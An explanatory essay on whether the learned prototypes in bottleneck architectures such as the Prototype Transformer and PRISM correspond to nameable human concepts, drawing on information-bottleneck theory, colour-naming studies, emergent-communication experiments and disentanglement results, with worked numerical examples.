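# Bottleneck architectures and whether their prototypes match nameable concepts

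## Channels, prototypes and what it means to name a concept

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using weights set during training. In most networks, the information about any one thing, such as a bird's head or the topic of a sentence, is spread over hundreds of numbers, so a person usually learns little from inspecting one of them.

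Some researchers build a bottleneck into the network, a point that limits how much information can pass, and divide it into channels that each carry part of that information. In several of these designs, a learned vector called a prototype governs each channel. The researchers hope that the limit will force the channels to specialise, and that they will do so in concepts people already have words for. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) report in *Prototype Transformer* that the prototypes in a small language model came to capture "nameable concepts" such as "woman" during training.

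A network can divide its work neatly into parts that don't match any concept people have named.

### Vectors, similarity and prototypes

An activation is the number that a single unit of the network produces for a given input. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, and a vector of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Distances and angles work the same way there as in two dimensions. An embedding is a vector that represents a particular item, such as a word or a patch of an image. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token at every layer. Distances between embeddings are worth measuring because training tends to move items that call for similar treatment close together.

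Two measures recur. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares direction only:

$$\cos(z,p)=\frac{z\cdot p}{\|z\|\,\|p\|}$$

Here $z\cdot p$ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and $\|z\|$ is the length of $z$. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

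A prototype is a learned vector that the network compares with its inputs. For example, an input at (3, 4) can be compared with two prototypes, A at (4, 3) and B at (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5. The cosine similarity of the input with A is (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, and with B it is (3×5 + 4×0)/25 = 0.60. The squared distance from the input is 2 for A and 20 for B, so A is the better match on either measure. In some designs the score counts as evidence for an answer, and in others it determines how much of the input enters A's channel.

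Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, give a real case from a network that identifies birds. The head of a photographed clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. (Their score is a logarithm based on distance, so it can exceed 1.)

Prototype A is a position, and this arithmetic doesn't give it a name. Someone who wants to call it "sparrow head" has to look at which inputs land near it and guess what they have in common.

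### From handwritten digits to language models

Prototype methods are older than deep learning. As Le, Nguyen and colleagues recount in *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, classical pattern recognition classified a new case by its distance to a stored example or a class average, and vector quantization represented data by the entries of a short list, the codebook. Deep networks instead compare cases with prototypes in a space that the network learns.

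Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built an early network of this kind for handwritten digits. It compresses an image of 784 pixels into 40 numbers, measures the distance from that point to each of 15 prototypes, and classifies the image from those 15 distances alone. One term in the training objective pulls every prototype towards at least one training image, and another pulls every training image towards some prototype. A decoder can turn a prototype back into a picture, so a person can see that it is, for instance, a 3. The network got 99.22% of the test digits right, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network, so using prototypes barely reduced accuracy on this easy task. Chen and colleagues later used prototypes for parts of images instead of whole images, and did without the decoder. They replaced each prototype with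 the nearest patch from a training photograph, and that patch serves as the picture.

Language models are a harder case because they choose among a whole vocabulary at every step. Giving each prototype its own score for every token in that vocabulary would take far too many parameters. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by placing the prototypes just before the model's standard output step. Its model, PRISM, compares the final vector at each position with a bank of prototypes by cosine similarity, sets negative scores to zero, keeps only the few highest, and adds up those prototypes in proportion to their scores. PRISM also uses adapted versions of the two pulling terms from the digit network. PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters beat ordinary models of the same design on standard tests or stayed within 2.5 percentage points of them.

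The Prototype Transformer instead uses prototypes in every layer to sort incoming tokens into channels that later tokens read from.

These models use the word "prototype" for different things, and Li and colleagues warned that the term is overloaded. For them it means a vector very close to an actual training example, while in few-shot learning, where a model classifies from a handful of examples, it can mean the average of a class. In PRISM it is the centre of a cluster of token vectors. In the Prototype Transformer it is a free parameter that training adjusts to improve prediction. The difference matters for naming because people can look at the real examples when a prototype must be close to them, but otherwise can only work out its meaning from the tokens that enter its channel. Le and colleagues add that comparison with prototypes does not in itself make a model more interpretable than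 a plain linear classifier.

### How narrow is a bottleneck?

The term "bottleneck" covers several ways of narrowing a network. Designers can provide few channels, or provide many units but allow only a few to be active at once, as PRISM does. They can also restrict the number of bits. For example, a model that replaces a vector with the nearest of 32 codebook entries passes on only the choice of entry, which takes five bits. Or they can add random noise, which hides small differences but leaves large ones.

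Counting channels can therefore be very misleading. The larger Prototype Transformer has 32 channels per layer, and each holds a vector. The model halves its token vectors from 512 entries to 256 before they enter the channels, so the channels of one layer hold 32 × 256 = 8,192 numbers, 16 times as many as a single token's full vector. The layer is still a bottleneck because those 8,192 numbers have to summarise all the preceding text, up to 512 tokens in this model, whereas a standard transformer keeps separate vectors for each token. The number of channels may not be the tightest constraint. When Yordanov and colleagues tried a smaller version on longer texts, doubling the length of the vectors helped more than doubling the number of channels, though longer vectors also enlarge the rest of the network.

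In the Prototype Transformer, the prototype determines how strongly each token enters a channel, and the token then adds a separate vector of 256 numbers. A name such as "women" therefore describes which tokens enter the channel most strongly, but the vectors they add could also include who the women are, what they did and when. Information that a channel carries beyond the concept in its name is called leakage, and 256 numbers leave plenty of room for it.

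Nor does a bottleneck constrain anything that goes around it. A bypass is any path by which information reaches the output without passing through the bottleneck. PRISM has an explicit one. Write $z$ for the final vector, $\hat z$ for the weighted sum of the active prototypes, and $r = z - \hat z$ for the remainder. The model's scores for the next token are then

$$Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,Wp_i$$

where $W$ is the output step and $a_i$ is the score of the active prototype $p_i$. Whatever the prototypes miss, $r$ carries in full. Training penalises a large remainder, but Ley and colleagues are open about the fact that when $r$ dominates, the model relies on information outside the readable prototypes.

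The Prototype Transformer's bypass consists of skip-connections, which carry each token's vector past a layer's channels and add it back on the other side. Information from other tokens must pass through some channel once, but it can then travel along the skip-connections past all the later layers.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the absence of a bypass as the condition that, once the concepts' values are known, no other feature of the input should add information about the output. Neither PRISM nor the Prototype Transformer guarantees this. Concept bottleneck models, whose designers name each channel before training, are a more direct attempt to meet this condition.

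### Four claims about a channel

A nameable concept is a category that people can state in a word or short phrase and apply consistently to new examples. Barbiero and colleagues similarly describe a concept as a symbol tied to a set of examples, so that each can be used to identify the other. Replacing "red" with the Latin "rubrum" preserves the concept because both words refer to the same things, but replacing it with "unum" ("one") does not. Naming a channel is also a translation, and it fails when the inputs that excite the channel differ from the things people would call by that name.

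Psychologists can measure how consistently people name things. Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, used a large online survey in which people named colours. If six responses to a colour are "red" and four are "pink", the share of the most common name is 0.6. Their main measure is the chance that two responses picked at random agree, which is 0.47 in this example but only 0.33 if the other four responses each use a different name. In seven experiments, people learned new categories faster and more accurately when the colours or shapes that defined them had easy names. "Red" comes to mind as a hypothesis sooner than "that pinkish-purplish color" does. A researcher who inspects a channel is probably also quicker to think of concepts that English has a word for.

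The statement that a channel "captures a concept" can thus mean any of four things:

1. Specialisation: different channels respond to different inputs.
2. Coherence: the inputs that excite one channel belong together.
3. Nameability: people have a word or short phrase for what those inputs share, and can apply it to new ones.
4. Use: the model relies on the channel in the way the name suggests.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the rest. A polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated concepts, can be specialised without being coherent. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a subtle feature common to cats and cars but found none. Such units made individual neurons look like a poor place to search for concepts, but that view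 now needs some correction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary.

The same image classifier contains units that are specialised and coherent, but no ordinary word describes what they detect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in an early layer that fire where fine texture lies on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as where a hummingbird's head feathers meet a blurred background. Each neuron responds to its own range of angles. Object boundaries often look like this, but "boundary detector" would be the wrong label because the neurons also fire where the texture changes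 and no object ends. Similar neurons appear at about the same depth in three other classifiers, so they are not an accident of one network. The next layer uses them, mostly as one of several clues for finding the edges of objects.

The neurons do have a name now, but researchers had to coin it after a good deal of study, and the word most people would have tried first was wrong. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining words as a general policy, because researchers who examine models find machine concepts that only partly overlap with human ones.

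A single image patch does not show whether a prototype has captured colour, texture or shape. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *This Looks Like Those* that several patches make this easier to identify, for instance when they all share one shade of blue.

A wrong name can do more harm than a missing one, because people act on it. Ley and colleagues propose auditing a model by checking which prototypes contributed to an output, and removing unwanted behaviour by suppressing a prototype. Someone who suppresses a misnamed channel removes something else and leaves the unwanted behaviour in place. In medical imaging, Le and colleagues warn of prototypes that respond to text markers on an X-ray instead of signs of disease. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" beside such a prototype has a false reason to be confident.

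Language models now write many of the labels, and these labels may not tell a human reader what the concept is. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught models new words for particular behaviours and asked the models what the words meant. Some of the answers were "machine-only synonyms", words that people would see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on a model. For a word that stood for single-sentence answers, one model offered "lack", which no human reader would have connected with short answers. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports that the request "Give me a lack answer" did produce much shorter replies.

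Yordanov and colleagues advise treating prototype labels as approximations and concede that some of their prototypes remain polysemantic. Few studies test the fourth claim, which concerns what the model uses, even where the stakes are high. Of the 101 medical imaging papers that Le and colleagues analysed closely, 26 offer explanations in terms of image parts or past cases, and four of those test whether the explanations are faithful to what the model does.

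## Why compression produces categories, and when they have names

A network that passes many different inputs through a few channels has to represent some of them the same way. Inputs that share a representation form a category, so compression produces categories almost by definition. It is much less obvious that people should have words for these categories. That depends on which differences between inputs the network can discard and still do its task, a question that information theory can state exactly.

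### Measuring what a channel keeps

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, because one yes-or-no answer settles it, and a choice among four equally likely objects has two. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since anyone can guess the result most of the time. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

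Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty about one variable that disappears when someone learns another:

$$I(X;Z)=H(X)-H(X\mid Z)$$

Here $H(X\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Z$. The mutual information is 0 if $X$ and $Z$ are independent, and equals the entropy of $X$ if $Z$ identifies $X$ exactly.

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, combines two such quantities. An input $X$ passes through a compressed code $Z$, which has to predict a target $Y$. The best code is the one that minimises

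$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y)$$

The first term is the code's complexity, or how much it reveals about the input. The second is its accuracy, or how much it reveals about the target, and $\beta$ sets how many bits of complexity a bit of accuracy is worth. In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) call the ideal code "minimal-sufficient", meaning that it keeps everything in the input that bears on the target and as little else as possible. They add that such a code is very hard to obtain from data as complicated as images. Network builders usually just fix the size of the channel and train for accuracy, which imposes the same tradeoff more crudely. Minimal concept bottleneck models, however, do add the two-term objective to channels that have names from the start.

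### Four objects and one bit

Suppose an object is equally likely to be red and round, red and square, green and round, or green and square. Identifying it takes two bits, but the channel carries only one.

Suppose first that the target is the object's colour. The obvious code sends "red" or "green" and ignores shape. Its complexity and accuracy are both one bit, so with $\beta = 2$ the objective is 1 − 2 = −1. Sending nothing scores 0. Sending the exact object would also score 0, if the channel were wide enough, because the extra bit about shape adds complexity without adding accuracy. The best categories are therefore "red" and "green", which both have names.

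The target could instead be whether colour and shape match, where red goes with round and green with square. For example, a game might pay out only on red balls and green blocks. Half of the red objects match and half don't, so the code "red" no longer helps predict the target. The best code groups the red round object with the green square one.

| What the code sends | Complexity | Accuracy, target is colour | Accuracy, target is the match |
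|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Red or green | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Round or square | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Match or mismatch | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The exact object | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The matching category also scores −1, the same as "red", but English has no ordinary word for it. The objective contains only probabilities, so it can't distinguish between the two categories. Swapping the labels "red square" and "green square" turns the colour problem into the matching problem without changing any number in the calculation.

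If the target is the object itself, as in a network that learns to reproduce its input, then colour, shape and match are equally good to encode in one bit. Each splits the objects in half, and one bit can't carry more information than that.

Compression keeps whatever predicts the target. The resulting categories have names only if the target divides things roughly where people do, and nothing in the objective ensures that it does.

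### Human vocabularies are close to the optimum

The best argument for expecting a network's categories to have names comes from linguistics. A vocabulary is also a bottleneck. A speaker has one of countless shades of color in mind and says one of a few words, and the listener has to infer the shade from that word. If human words are nearly optimal codes, a network under similar pressure may arrive at similar categories.

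Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues tested the first half of this on colour in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018). They used data from American English and the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. In their model, the meaning of a chip is a narrow probability distribution around its position in a three-dimensional space based on human colour perception. The width of the distribution is based on the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. Complexity is the information that a word carries about the speaker's intended meaning, and accuracy is the information it gives the listener about the colour.

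For each value of $\beta$ there is a best possible naming system. Up to $\beta = 1$, that system uses a single word for every colour, and as $\beta$ rises the colours split into more and more categories. Zaslavsky and colleagues adjusted only $\beta$ for each language, choosing the value that brought the language closest to the optimum, and measured the remaining gap. For languages they had left out when estimating how often people need to talk about each colour, the average gap was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under a rival principle that measures complexity by counting common colour terms. The optimal systems also resembled the real ones, with an average dissimilarity of 0.18 (0 means identical), compared with 0.47 for the rival principle.

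Colour might be a special case, since it is a smooth space and its physiology is well understood. In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) therefore studied household containers, using 192 photographs that Dutch and French speakers had named. No standard perceptual space exists for bottles and boxes, so they built one from how 65 Dutch speakers had sorted the pictures into piles. For comparison, they made 10,000 hypothetical vocabularies per language by shuffling the naming patterns among the containers.

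| Monolingual speakers | Gap from the optimum | Dissimilarity to the optimal system |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Dutch, shuffled | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| French | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| French, shuffled | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Both real vocabularies did better than all their shuffled versions. The fit is imperfect, because the optimal systems for both languages separate *bouteille* from *flacon*, as French does, but Dutch speakers don't make that distinction in the same way. Dutch and French are closely related, so the result is hardly evidence about language in general. For animals, the same study compared a sequence of optimal systems with a proposed order, based on 144 languages, in which languages acquire words such as "fish", "bird" and "snake". The sequence matched parts of that order, though other scholars had criticised the order for resting on imprecise data.

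Language change also provides some evidence. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* compares colour naming in Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, across four decades. The system changed but stayed near the optimum, which would be unlikely if the categories had merely drifted.

### Whether efficiency is the right explanation

Linguists disagree about whether this trade-off shapes vocabularies. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, a survey of the field, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) call most such accounts "how-possibly" explanations, which show that a general pressure could have produced the pattern but not that it did. The models also assume that speakers of every language need to talk about each meaning equally often, which can't be quite right. Outside colour, modellers have more to decide, and *On the Optimality of Kinship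 Naming* (2025) objects that existing applications often rely on ad hoc choices.

One technical criticism that bears directly on names is that the bottleneck's measure of complexity often stays the same when a language gains exact synonyms. If speakers pick between two words for red at random, their choice adds no information about the colour, so the mutual information doesn't change, although anyone learning the language has an extra word to remember. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also point out that when each meaning always gets the same word, complexity depends only on how often speakers use each word. A compact category and an arbitrarily shaped one are equally complex if people use them equally often. In the four-object example, "red" and "match" both have a complexity of one bit.

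Human categories tend to be compact, and some linguists think this explains more than it is usually given credit for. The usual term is convexity, which means that a word that applies to two things also applies to everything between them. The categories "match" and "mismatch" can't both be convex. Suppose red matches round and green matches square. An object halfway between red and green, and halfway between round and square, then lies between the two matching objects and also between the two mismatched ones, but it can't belong to both categories. According to *Convexity (probably) makes languages efficient*, a general bias towards convex categories helps languages balance simplicity and informativeness, and the most convex colour systems balance the two best.

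*On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) shows that convexity and efficiency do not entail each other. Efficiency was better than convexity at distinguishing real colour vocabularies from hypothetical variants, and convexity added little. This seems to favour the bottleneck account for colour, but that account still relies on assumptions about shape. The analysis starts with a space, taken from human perception, in which similar shades lie close together and confusing two nearby shades loses little information. Compact categories do well because of that space.

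### Efficient codes that no language uses

Inferring that a compressed category is nameable requires assuming that every efficient code is a human vocabulary. That doesn't follow even if every human vocabulary is an efficient code, and there is direct evidence against it.

Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 100 artificial colour vocabularies of each size from three to ten words. Each word had a prototype, a point picked at random from the colour chart, and the probability that a colour would get the word fell with its squared distance from that point. These systems were nearly optimal and, on the whole, more efficient than real languages of similar complexity. Yet 38% of them resembled no language in the World Color Survey, by a threshold that Carlsson and colleagues based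 on clear examples of dissimilar systems. These unfamiliar systems were also more efficient than the human ones.

This result challenges the expectation that prototypes will match human concepts. All the prototypes within a system are weighted equally, so a colour's most probable name is that of the nearest prototype, and the resulting regions are always convex. The categories are therefore compact as well as efficient, in a space that models human vision, yet many aren't ones that people use.

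Networks that learn to communicate can also name colours efficiently without fully matching human categories. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a game in which one has to tell the other which colour it received. The resulting naming systems closely matched human ones in their balance of complexity and accuracy, but only when the networks had to use discrete symbols. Carlsson and colleagues note that the networks' categories still departed to some extent from those of human languages.

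Carlsson and colleagues narrowed the gap by adding another pressure. They trained small networks in generations. Each new speaker learned from 300 examples of its predecessor's naming, played a communication game with a listener, and then supplied examples for the next generation. The resulting systems were about as efficient as the random ones (a median efficiency gap of 0.07 against 0.09) and tended to be more like human languages. They also stayed within the human range of complexity when the networks had 100 words available. Learning without communication, or communication without generations of learners, gave less clear results. The full setup required vocabularies to be learnable from a few examples, a constraint that doesn't normally apply to the channels inside a single network.

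Models trained on a great deal of human text may already have the missing structure. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky had language models learn colour names from examples and pass them on in a similar chain. The models made random naming systems more efficient, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of trade-offs found among human languages. The other models settled on simple systems.

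### Matching artificial words to concepts

Colours have no agreed list of correct categories, which makes it hard to say how far an artificial code is from a nameable one. *Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) avoids this problem by using games built from known concepts. A sender network receives a set of objects, some of which are targets because they satisfy a rule such as "red triangle". It sends a message of arbitrary symbols, its "words", and a receiver network has to pick out the targets. One game uses pictures and has 17 concepts (five shapes, six colours and six positions). The other uses abstract objects with five attributes of ten values each, which gives 50 concepts.

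After training, the researchers count how often each word occurs in messages about rules that contain each concept. An algorithm then pairs each word with at most one concept, and each concept with at most one word, so that the total count is as high as possible. The score is the share of word uses that fit the pairing, with a penalty when a message has more or fewer words than the rule has concepts. A score of 1 would mean that every word translates one concept. When the score is lower, the pairing also shows what went wrong, such as a word that covers several concepts, words left without a concept, or concepts that no word expresses.

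The best result came from the 50-concept game in which each rule used a single concept. The sender could form 64 words and used 50, the receiver classified 92% of objects correctly, and the score was 0.73. When the rules combined four concepts, accuracy fell to 77% and the score to 0.23. In the picture game, another pair of networks reached 84% accuracy with 11 words for 17 concepts, and ten of the concepts were matched to a word. The networks could evidently get most answers right without a word for each concept.

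Carmeli and colleagues also tested channels that were too wide or too narrow. In one wide version of the picture game, each message had four words of 64 binary digits each. Accuracy rose to 99.1%, but the sender used 3,899 different words for 17 concepts, and only about 1% of its word uses fitted the pairing. All 1,000 test messages were different, so the sender was presumably describing the particular pictures instead of the rule. With no real limit on the channel, it had no pressure to form categories.

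In the narrow version, the sender could send only one word from a vocabulary of eight, while each rule combined four of the 50 concepts. The receiver got 65.5% of objects right, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 4,000 concept mentions in the test rules, 3,332 were of concepts that no word matched. Much of that was unavoidable, since eight words can match at most eight concepts one to one. But when the sender used a word, the concept paired with it appeared in the rule only 21% of the time. Any given concept should appear in about 8% of such rules, so the words carried some information about their paired concepts but were very poor names for them. The eight words had to cover 901 different rules, so each had to stand for many rules.

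Allowing more words didn't fix this. With 64 available, the same kind of sender used 21, and its score rose only from 0.052 to 0.058.

The method is biased because it credits only words that stand for a single listed concept. A word that always meant "red triangle" would score lower, even though people can easily name red triangles. Someone must also list the right concepts in advance, which is possible for coloured shapes but much harder for ordinary text. A low score therefore shows that the code doesn't match the designers' list, but people may still be able to name what its words stand for.

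### Why unlabelled data can't settle the matter

A better training method might not have enabled the networks in these games to recover natural concepts from the data alone. Researchers working on disentanglement have looked for methods that give each underlying factor of variation, such as an object's size or colour, its own number, so that changing one factor changes only that number. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

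The theorem starts from two or more independent factors with continuous values. It states that there are infinitely many ways to transform them into new factors that have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, although each new factor depends on all of the old. For example, let size $a$ and brightness $b$ be independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Then

$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}},\qquad v=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

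are also independent and follow that bell curve. A world built from size and brightness produces the same images, equally often, as a world built from these two mixtures. A learner that receives only the images has no way to tell which world they come from. If its representation separates the factors of one, it mixes up those of the other. The result doesn't depend on the symmetry of the bell curve: *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, notes that it also holds for factors whose values are spread evenly over a range.

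The four objects have a discrete version of the same ambiguity. They could come from independent choices of colour and shape, or from independent choices of colour and match, which together determine shape. A learner sees only four equally common objects, which is consistent with both explanations.

The proof assumes that the factors are independent, that the learner gets no labels or other hints, and that any process might have generated the data. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for factors that aren't independent. They add that learning such representations may still be possible in practice, because real data has structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. In that case, what is learned depends partly on the choice of method. The architectures that Webb and colleagues review are an example. They pass on only relations between objects, such as "same" and "different",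 and discard what the objects are. The later layers therefore receive similar input from a picture of a cat between two dogs and one of a car between two planes. One of these networks learned such patterns from as few as four examples. The channel carries a relation with an ordinary name, "same", because the designers restricted it to relations.

Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods, training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. All six methods were variants of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and two of them restricted the capacity of the bottleneck. The random starting point and the choice of settings affected how well a model separated the factors more than the choice of method did. Some models separated them well, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without using the labels.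 This is a serious practical problem, because someone who already has labels for every factor has little need for a method that discovers them.

### The same encoder with two targets

If the target decides which categories form, changing only the target should change the categories. Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) ran roughly this experiment in *SEMASIA*. They trained an encoder with four convolutional layers on three standard image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, and small photographs of animals and vehicles. In one version, a second part of the network used the compressed vector to classify the image, and in the other, to reconstruct it pixel by pixel.

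Under classification, the vectors formed compact clusters, one for each class. They also formed larger groups that weren't in the labels, with animals apart from vehicles and shoes apart from other clothing. Under reconstruction, these clusters did not form. The digits and the clothing still grouped modestly by class, probably because items of the same class look alike.

Pandolfo and colleagues judged this from plots made with t-SNE, which reduces vectors to one or two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. Such plots can hide structure, so the reconstruction network may well have kept the class information in an arrangement that is harder to see. Still, we would expect this contrast from the example with four objects. The class labels were human words such as "dog" and "truck", and training on them taught the encoder which differences to preserve. Training on reconstruction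 gave the difference between a dog and a cat no more weight than an equally large difference in the background.

A language model's target is less explicit than a set of class labels, but the model learns to predict text that people wrote, which is full of human categories. A channel that distinguishes women from men helps predict whether "she" or "he" comes next, so there is good reason to expect some nameable channels. There is just as much reason to expect channels that group things only because they have the same effect on the next token, even if the grouping would look odd to a person.

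## How the Prototype Transformer routes information through channels

A language model needs earlier words to predict the next one. After "Auckland women say", for example, "they" is a likely continuation, but "say" alone gives no hint of that. Most language models bring such information forward with self-attention. Each token produces three vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update the token at position $i$, the model compares its query with the keys of all tokens up to and including $i$, and adds up their values in proportion to the match:

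$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{s\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_s)}$$

The formula on the right is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. *LoLA* (2025) likens self-attention to a look-up table, because the model stores a key and a value for every past token and can go back to any of them. Self-attention is flexible but takes a lot of computation, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

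Yordanov and colleagues presented the Prototype Transformer at the ICML conference in 2026. It uses the design of LLaMA-3, one of Meta's open language models, and replaces only the self-attention. Earlier tokens add information to channels, and later tokens retrieve it, so the model never compares tokens with each other directly.

### One step through the channels

Let $x_j$ be the vector of token $j$ when it reaches a given layer, and let $P_k$ be the prototype of channel $k$, a vector of the same length. The write gate takes their dot product and computes the share of token $j$ that enters channel $k$:

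$$w_{jk}=\frac{\exp(x_j\cdot P_k/\tau_w)}{\sum_{m=1}^{R}\exp(x_j\cdot P_m/\tau_w)}$$

Here $R$ is the number of channels and $\tau_w$ is a learned temperature. A higher temperature makes the shares more even. Because a token's shares add up to 1 across the channels, a larger share in one channel leaves less for the others.

Each channel keeps a running average of what has entered it. At position $i$, channel $k$ holds

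$$c_{ik}=\frac{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{jk}\,Vx_j}{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{jk}}$$

The matrix $V$ produces the vector, half as long as $x_j$, that a token adds to the channels. Each channel learns its own $\beta_k$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes older tokens count for less. Dividing by the total weight turns the sum into an average. The sum stops at the token before $i$, so unlike in self-attention, a token can't draw on itself.

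A token's weight falls by half every

$$t_{1/2}^{(k)}=-\frac{\ln 2}{\ln\beta_k}$$

steps, which is the channel's half-life. With $\beta_k=0.95$ it is 13.5 tokens. In the larger model that Yordanov and colleagues trained, three quarters of the prototypes had half-lives of 13.4 tokens or less. One in layer 8 had a half-life of 0.14, so its channel usually holds little besides the token just before. A short half-life doesn't always mean a short memory, though. If one token enters a channel strongly and hardly anything follows, the discount cancels out of the fraction and the average barely moves. Old content fades only when new content replaces it.

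The read gate decides how much the current token takes from each channel, and the results add up to the layer's output:

$$r_{ik}=\frac{\exp(Wx_i\cdot P_k/\tau_r)}{\sum_{m=1}^{R}\exp(Wx_i\cdot P_m/\tau_r)},\qquad y_i=U\sum_{k=1}^{R}r_{ik}\,c_{ik}$$

$\tau_r$ is the read gate's own temperature. The matrix $W$ lets a token read from channels that it wouldn't enter. For example, a verb's token can read information about its subject. $U$ turns the result back into a full-length vector. The model multiplies $y_i$ by a learned number $\alpha$, the alpha gate, and adds the product to $x_i$, which arrives along the skip-connection. An ordinary feed-forward network then processes each token separately before the next layer.

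### A two-channel example

Suppose a layer has two channels with prototypes $P_1=(2,0)$ and $P_2=(0,2)$, and both temperatures are 1. In "Auckland women say", the vector for "Auckland" is (0, 1) and the vector for "women" is (1, 0). $V$ multiplies each vector by 10, so "Auckland" adds (0, 10) and "women" adds (10, 0). The scores of "women" against the two prototypes are 2 and 0, so its share in channel 1 is $e^2/(e^2+1)=0.88$.

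Channel 1 has $\beta=0.5$, a half-life of one token, and channel 2 has $\beta=0.9$, a half-life of 6.6 tokens. When the model reaches "say", "women" is one step back and "Auckland" is two. In channel 1, "women" has a weight of 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 and "Auckland" has a weight of 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.94 and 0.06.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "Auckland" that enters | 0.12 | 0.88 |
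| Share of "women" that enters | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Weight of "Auckland" in the average | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Weight of "women" in the average | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Contents when the model reaches "say" | (9.4, 0.6) | (1.3, 8.7) |
| Share that "say" reads | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The last row assumes that $W$ turns "say" into (0.5, 0), which scores 1 against $P_1$ and 0 against $P_2$. The output before $U$ is 0.73 × (9.4, 0.6) + 0.27 × (1.3, 8.7) = (7.2, 2.8). Self-attention would give the same result with a weight of 0.72 on "women" and 0.28 on "Auckland".

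Like self-attention, the Prototype Transformer computes a weighted average over earlier tokens, but its weights are more constrained. If "women" and "girls" enter all the channels in the same proportions, no later token can use one and ignore the other, except based on how long ago each appeared. Self-attention doesn't have this limit because each token has its own key.

Dolga, Maystre and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a similar mechanism in *Latte*. It also compares tokens with learned vectors, averages the tokens into a fixed number of channels and reads the averages back. Unlike the Prototype Transformer, Latte uses separate learned vectors for writing and reading, and has no time discount. It was designed to process long texts with less computation, which is reason enough to use channels even if they don't match nameable concepts.

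### Does averaging force channels to specialise?

Yordanov and colleagues argue that sending all communication through a few channels encourages the network to specialise them by meaning, and that this is "likely" why the prototypes come to match nameable concepts. The specialisation could arise because a channel that averages several unrelated meanings represents none of them well. Training would then favour sending different meanings to different channels, and each prototype would have to pick out one kind of content.

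The equations support part of this. If all 32 prototypes were identical, every token would enter every channel with a share of 1/32, and the channels would differ only in how quickly old content faded. The layer could average the whole text at several speeds, but no later token could pick out "women". Predicting text well requires more than these averages, so training would tend to make the prototypes differ.

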